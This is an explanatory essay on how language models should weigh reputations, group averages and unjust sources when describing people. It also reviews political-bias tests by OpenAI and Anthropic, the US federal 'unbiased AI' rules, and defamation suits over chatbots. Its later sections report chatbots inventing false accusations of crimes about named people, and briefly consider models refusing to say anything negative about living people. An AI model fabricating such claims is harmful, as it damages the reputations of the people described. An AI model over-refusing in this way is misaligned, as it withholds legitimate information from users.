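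Even when the question is open, a model can misuse a name, for example by counting the same evidence twice. If the newspaper's stories were in the training text, the 20% may already reflect them, and it would be a mistake to raise it to 56% when a user pastes in one of those stories.

A report can also be weaker evidence when it is about an unpopular person. Suppose readers enjoy accusations against the minister with the history of hidden payments, whether true or false, so newspapers would publish a true one 50% of the time and a false one 40% of the time. A report is then only 1.25 times as likely if the accusation is true as if it is false, and it raises the probability that the accusation is true from 20% to just 24%. A bad reputation can therefore be a reason to trust a hostile story less, which a model would miss if it had only learned to associate this minister's name with scandal.

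Some tasks require a model to ignore its prior about a person or group, even though that prior is informative. Courts in many countries limit what jurors may hear about a defendant's earlier convictions, partly because jurors could give them too much weight. Someone who asks a model to grade complaints on their contents alone wants the same restriction.

In both cases the model should write that a newspaper has accused the minister, not that the minister took a bribe, because 56% doesn't establish guilt. The studies of names don't test whether a shift is the right size, so they can't show whether models use a person's record sensibly or are biased against certain people.

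### From a group to its members

A group's average is much weaker evidence about a person than that person's own record. Suppose courts have convicted 2% of the Red Party's politicians of corruption and 1% of the Blue Party's. The Red rate is twice as high, but 98% of Red politicians have no conviction, so a model that described an unfamiliar one as probably corrupt would nearly always be wrong.

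With the two rates as priors, the same newspaper report gives probabilities of about 9% and 5%. So a real twofold difference between the parties justifies a gap of only about four percentage points between two strangers from different parties. Once the model knows something about the individual, such as thirty years of clean accounts, the party should matter even less.

The average has the most influence when a model has little information about someone, as with private individuals and obscure politicians. A first name is an even poorer basis for a judgement, since people called Piotr don't all belong to the same party or have the same record.

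Using a group average can be unfair even when it slightly improves predictions, because it means judging a person by what others did. People disagree about when this is unfair. Many people accept that insurers charge young drivers more, but many countries prohibit employers from judging applicants by nationality. Language models do both kinds of work, so no single rule about group averages will suit all their tasks.

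The averages may also be wrong. If investigators examine Red politicians twice as closely as Blue ones, they could find twice as many crimes even if both parties are equally corrupt.

### When the sources are unjust

Between 1999 and 2015, British courts convicted more than 900 people who ran local post offices of crimes such as theft, fraud and false accounting. Much of the evidence came from Horizon, an accounting system that showed money missing when it wasn't. In 2024, new laws overturned hundreds of the convictions at once.

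A model trained on local newspapers in 2010 would have learned to describe these people as thieves. It would have represented its sources fairly and matched the court records, but it would still have been wrong. A conviction is about the best evidence of misconduct a model can have, so this case is a problem for defining accuracy by official findings. It also shows why the date of a source matters, since for some of these people there may be several old articles about the conviction and none about its reversal.

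Religious groups can have unjust reputations that are centuries old. Outsiders have long written that the Yazidis, a religious minority mostly from northern Iraq, worship the devil. The claim is false, but the Islamic State group used it to justify killing and enslaving thousands of Yazidis from 2014 onwards. An accurate description of the Yazidis can include this reputation, as long as it also explains that the reputation is false.

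The number of documents that repeat a claim is a poor guide to whether it is true. Suppose three websites copy the newspaper's report about the minister who started at 2%. The copies add no new evidence, so the probability should stay at 9%. A model that treated just three of the four versions as independent would multiply the odds by 5 three times and reach 72%. Something similar could happen with the many near-copies of state-scripted articles in Chinese training data.

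Wikipedia's editors have dealt with these problems for more than twenty years, and their rules combine several of the four standards. Under the neutral point of view policy, editors should represent the significant views in reliable sources fairly and in proportion, so views don't all get equal space and fringe claims may get none. Editors should also state undisputed facts plainly and attribute opinions to the people who hold them. An article can therefore call Madoff a fraudster, while one about the prime minister would explain who accuses her and how she replies.

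A second policy, on biographies of living persons, is stricter about damaging claims. Editors must immediately remove contentious claims about a living person that have no source or a poor one. If several reliable sources document an allegation against a public figure, the article should include it, along with any denial, even if the person dislikes it. For people who aren't public figures, the policy asks editors to seriously consider leaving out an accusation of crime unless a court has convicted the person.

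This policy deliberately accepts some omissions to protect innocent people, and it would suit language models well, especially in answers about private individuals. It gives less protection to small groups and organisations, and little to a religion with millions of members.

Wikipedia's rules also depend on which sources its editors consider reliable, and critics, including Elon Musk, argue that those choices favour the left. The rules would also be harder to apply in a chatbot. Wikipedia articles have citations, a public history of changes and a page where the subject can object, but someone whom a chatbot describes badly in a private conversation may never find out.

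### Is neutrality possible at all?

Buyl and colleagues found that descriptions of political figures vary with a model's language and origin, and they doubt that true neutrality is attainable. They draw on the philosophers Michel Foucault and Antonio Gramsci, who argued that the idea of ideological neutrality is mistaken and may be harmful. On this view, what counts as neutral depends on the judge's culture and ideology, so calling a model "biased" means treating an arbitrary position as neutral.

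They prefer an idea from the political theorist Chantal Mouffe, agonistic pluralism, in which rival viewpoints compete openly and nobody tries to suppress the differences. Applied to language models, this leads to several recommendations:

- People should treat a model's ideological stance as one of the criteria for choosing it, along with cost and factual accuracy.
- Developers should be open about design choices that affect the stance, and could let users adjust it.
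- Regulators should require transparency and prevent a few models from dominating the market, instead of trying to enforce neutrality.
- Governments might support home-grown models that reflect local views, particularly for languages with little training data.

The argument is convincing about descriptions, where someone has to choose which true facts come first, such as Philipp Lenard's physics or his Nazism. It is much weaker against the same-treatment standard. People with opposite politics don't need a neutral viewpoint to agree that a label shouldn't change with a country's name when the text settles the answer, or that a model shouldn't invent a criminal conviction.

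Pluralism helps people who compare several models, but many people probably use only one. It offers little to a private person whom every model describes wrongly. Home-grown models could also give governments more control over how the public sees government critics. The Chinese models that rated human rights activists so low add to the diversity of models worldwide, but someone who can use only those models doesn't benefit from it.

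Of the recommendations, transparency has the fewest drawbacks. Supporters of neutrality need it too, because nobody can check a claim of fairness without knowing what the developer did.

### How OpenAI and Anthropic test for political bias

Both companies published definitions and tests in late 2025. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) lists five forms of bias:

- dismissing the user's political viewpoint
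- amplifying the political slant of the user's question
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side selectively where several legitimate viewpoints exist
- refusing political questions without a good reason

The test has about 500 questions on 100 topics, with five versions per topic that range from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. GPT-5 scored the answers from 0 (objective) to 1 (very biased). Of the older models, GPT-4o scored 0.107 and o3 scored 0.138. The GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower. Charged liberal questions reduced objectivity more than charged conservative ones did.

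OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers to real users show any political bias. That figure includes answers about recipes and computer code, so it is a poor measure of how often political answers are biased.

The fourth form of bias matters most for reputations. It applies only where several legitimate viewpoints exist, so a model can report Madoff's conviction without balancing it with a defence of him. But in this test, OpenAI decides which viewpoints are legitimate, through its written standards and a model it made. The test also varies the slant of the question but not the politician's name, so a model could score well and still describe one party's politicians more coldly.

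Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) uses 1,350 pairs of requests from opposing sides of 150 topics, such as one about Democratic and one about Republican healthcare policy. The tasks include essays, stories and jokes. The main score, even-handedness, measures whether both requests get answers of similar depth, helpfulness and strength of evidence. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and two Claude models scored between 94% and 97%, GPT-5 scored 89% and Llama 4 scored 66%.

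The comparison wasn't entirely even, because the Claude models ran with a system prompt that included instructions to be even-handed, while GPT-5 and Gemini ran without one. The main judge was also a Claude model. As judges, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on the even-handedness of 92% of pairs, while human graders agreed on 85% in a similar exercise.

Judges can agree on most ratings and still differ on what they count as fair. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair of answers as even-handed when one was polite but didn't do what the user had asked. This mattered most for Llama 4. Giving one user a full essay praising a politician and another only a bland acknowledgement is not equal treatment.

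Even-handedness works well for policies, where both sides usually have serious arguments, but it can conflict with accuracy when the subject is a person. Suppose one user asks a model to argue that Senator A is honest, another asks it to argue the same about Senator B, and only Senator A has been convicted of bribery. If the model gave both users equally strong evidence, it would mislead the first. Anthropic lists factual accuracy among its goals for Claude, but the even-handedness score doesn't measure it. The company also acknowledges that political bias has no agreed definition and that the test mostly covers American politics and single replies.

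Andrew Hall of the Stanford Graduate School of Business and two co-authors took a different approach and asked the public. They found that users overwhelmingly see some popular models as leaning left, and that a small change to the prompt led many models to give answers that users trusted more and found more neutral. Developers need to know this, but perceived slant is a poor test of accuracy about people, because loyal supporters of a convicted politician may consider any mention of the conviction biased.

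### Neutrality as a condition of government contracts

In July 2025, President Trump signed *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), an executive order that covers the language models federal agencies buy but doesn't regulate models sold to the public. Its first principle, "truth-seeking", requires models to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. The second, "ideological neutrality", requires them to be nonpartisan and prohibits developers from intentionally building in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

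The order thus sensibly treats accuracy and neutrality as separate requirements, but it doesn't explain what to do when they seem to conflict. Under the accuracy requirement, an official who asks about a governor with a corruption conviction should get a plain answer. Whether someone could call that answer partisan under the neutrality requirement depends on what "neutral" means.

There are reasonable arguments for and against the order. A government has good grounds to avoid models that alter facts to suit an agenda, and one of the order's examples, a model that changed the race or sex of historical figures in images, is a failure of accuracy. But the order calls diversity, equity and inclusion a "destructive" ideology and gives it as the only example of a dogma, so the order is not itself neutral. Buyl and colleagues had warned that such rules are open to political abuse. Trump's very low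 score in the largest name-substitution test gives his administration some grounds to suspect bias, but the administration also has an interest in how developers correct any bias.

Russell Vought, director of the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal agencies, issued the guidance for agencies in December 2025 as *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025). New contracts for language models must include terms on the two principles, and agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing rules. Sellers must provide basic documents, such as a description of the model, and a way for users to report violations. Agencies can also ask for the results of bias tests, such as tests that use pairs of prompts on political topics. The guidance expires in December 2027 unless the Office extends it.

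Much of this is closer to transparency than to enforced neutrality. The order lets companies meet part of the neutrality requirement by disclosing system prompts, specifications or evaluations, which is similar to what Buyl's team recommends.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles purchasing for much of the government, then had to turn the principles into a contract clause. The clause's wording changed considerably during 2026.

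| Version | What the contractor must do about bias |
|---|---|
| March draft | Make "commercial efforts" to ensure that the model follows the two principles |
| June draft | Ensure that the model follows them |
| Final clause | Make "reasonable efforts" to have the model answer factual questions accurately and objectively, and acknowledge uncertainty |

The June draft also let the government test models without warning, using benchmarks that it didn't have to disclose in advance (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026, *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*). A company therefore couldn't know which meaning of "neutral" its model had to satisfy. Microsoft, Nvidia and Palantir were among the companies that objected to the draft, and the "unbiased AI principles" were one of the disputed points (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry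 concerns, comments show*).

Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that the final clause mostly drops the phrase "unbiased AI principles" and no longer bans "partisan or ideological judgments". The clause took effect on 19 October 2026. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, notes that a formal rulemaking process will follow, so the wording may change again. The executive order and the December guidance still apply to agencies.

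The new wording is better for descriptions of named people, because a company can meet it by reporting a conviction accurately. But the government can still test models for "bias" and "unsolicited ideological content" and stop using a model at any time. An accurate model could fail if the government's testers compared the tone of its descriptions of presidents and expected them all to be equally favourable.

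### False claims and damaging true ones

A false claim about a person is a different kind of fault from an unfavourable true one. In US law, only a false statement can be defamatory, however much a true one damages someone's reputation. Even so, the first American ruling in a defamation case about a chatbot went against the man the chatbot had described.

A journalist asked ChatGPT to summarise a legal complaint, and the summary falsely stated that the complaint accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of fraud and embezzlement (Covington, *Georgia Court Dismisses Defamation Suit Against AI Developer OpenAI*, 2025). Walters sued OpenAI, and a Georgia court dismissed the case in May 2025.

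The court found that no reasonable reader in the journalist's position would have taken the output as fact. ChatGPT had warned that it could be wrong, and the journalist admitted he hadn't believed it, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025). The judge also held that Walters, as a public figure, couldn't show "actual malice", as Mealey's reports in *OpenAI Escapes Radio Host's Claim That ChatGPT Defamed Him* (2025). In American law, actual malice means publishing a statement while knowing it is false or recklessly ignoring that possibility.

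Walters had argued that disclaimers shouldn't excuse false claims, and in his brief he called OpenAI "the high-tech equivalent of the neighborhood gossip" (quoted in Law360, *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit*, 2025). The comparison has some force, because a warning that any answer could be wrong doesn't tell a reader which one is. But the ruling depended heavily on the fact that the reader didn't believe the claim. The case would be stronger if an employer believed a similar claim and rejected an applicant because of it, and private individuals usually don't have to prove actual malice. According to commentary from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI, 2025), a newspaper that repeated such a claim would be at greater legal risk than the chatbot's maker.

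The conservative activist Robby Starbuck sued Meta because its chatbot made false statements about him, including that he took part in the January 2021 attack on the US Capitol. Meta settled in August 2025, and Starbuck agreed to advise the company on political bias. Both parties treated a false claim partly as a problem of political bias, although a model could make the same kind of error about anyone.

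Starbuck has also sued Google over false statements by its AI tools. In July 2026, Google failed to have the case thrown out (Claims Journal, *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit*, 2026), but that decision didn't settle who was right. *Defamation by AI Hallucination* (Calvert, 2026) discusses Starbuck's unusual argument for actual malice, which relies on the chatbot's alleged statements about Google. That seems like weak evidence, because a chatbot that invents facts about Starbuck can also invent them about Google.

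A tone test could easily miss the false claim about Walters, because "A complaint accuses Mark Walters of embezzlement" is calm and factual in style. Checking the claim against the complaint would reveal the error, since the complaint never mentioned him.

Fear of lawsuits could also make developers too cautious. A model that avoided saying anything bad about living people would rarely defame them, but it couldn't help someone check whether a financial adviser has a fraud conviction. Developers can reduce the legal risk and keep that information by having the model cite a court record for any claim of a crime, and leave the claim out if it can't find one.
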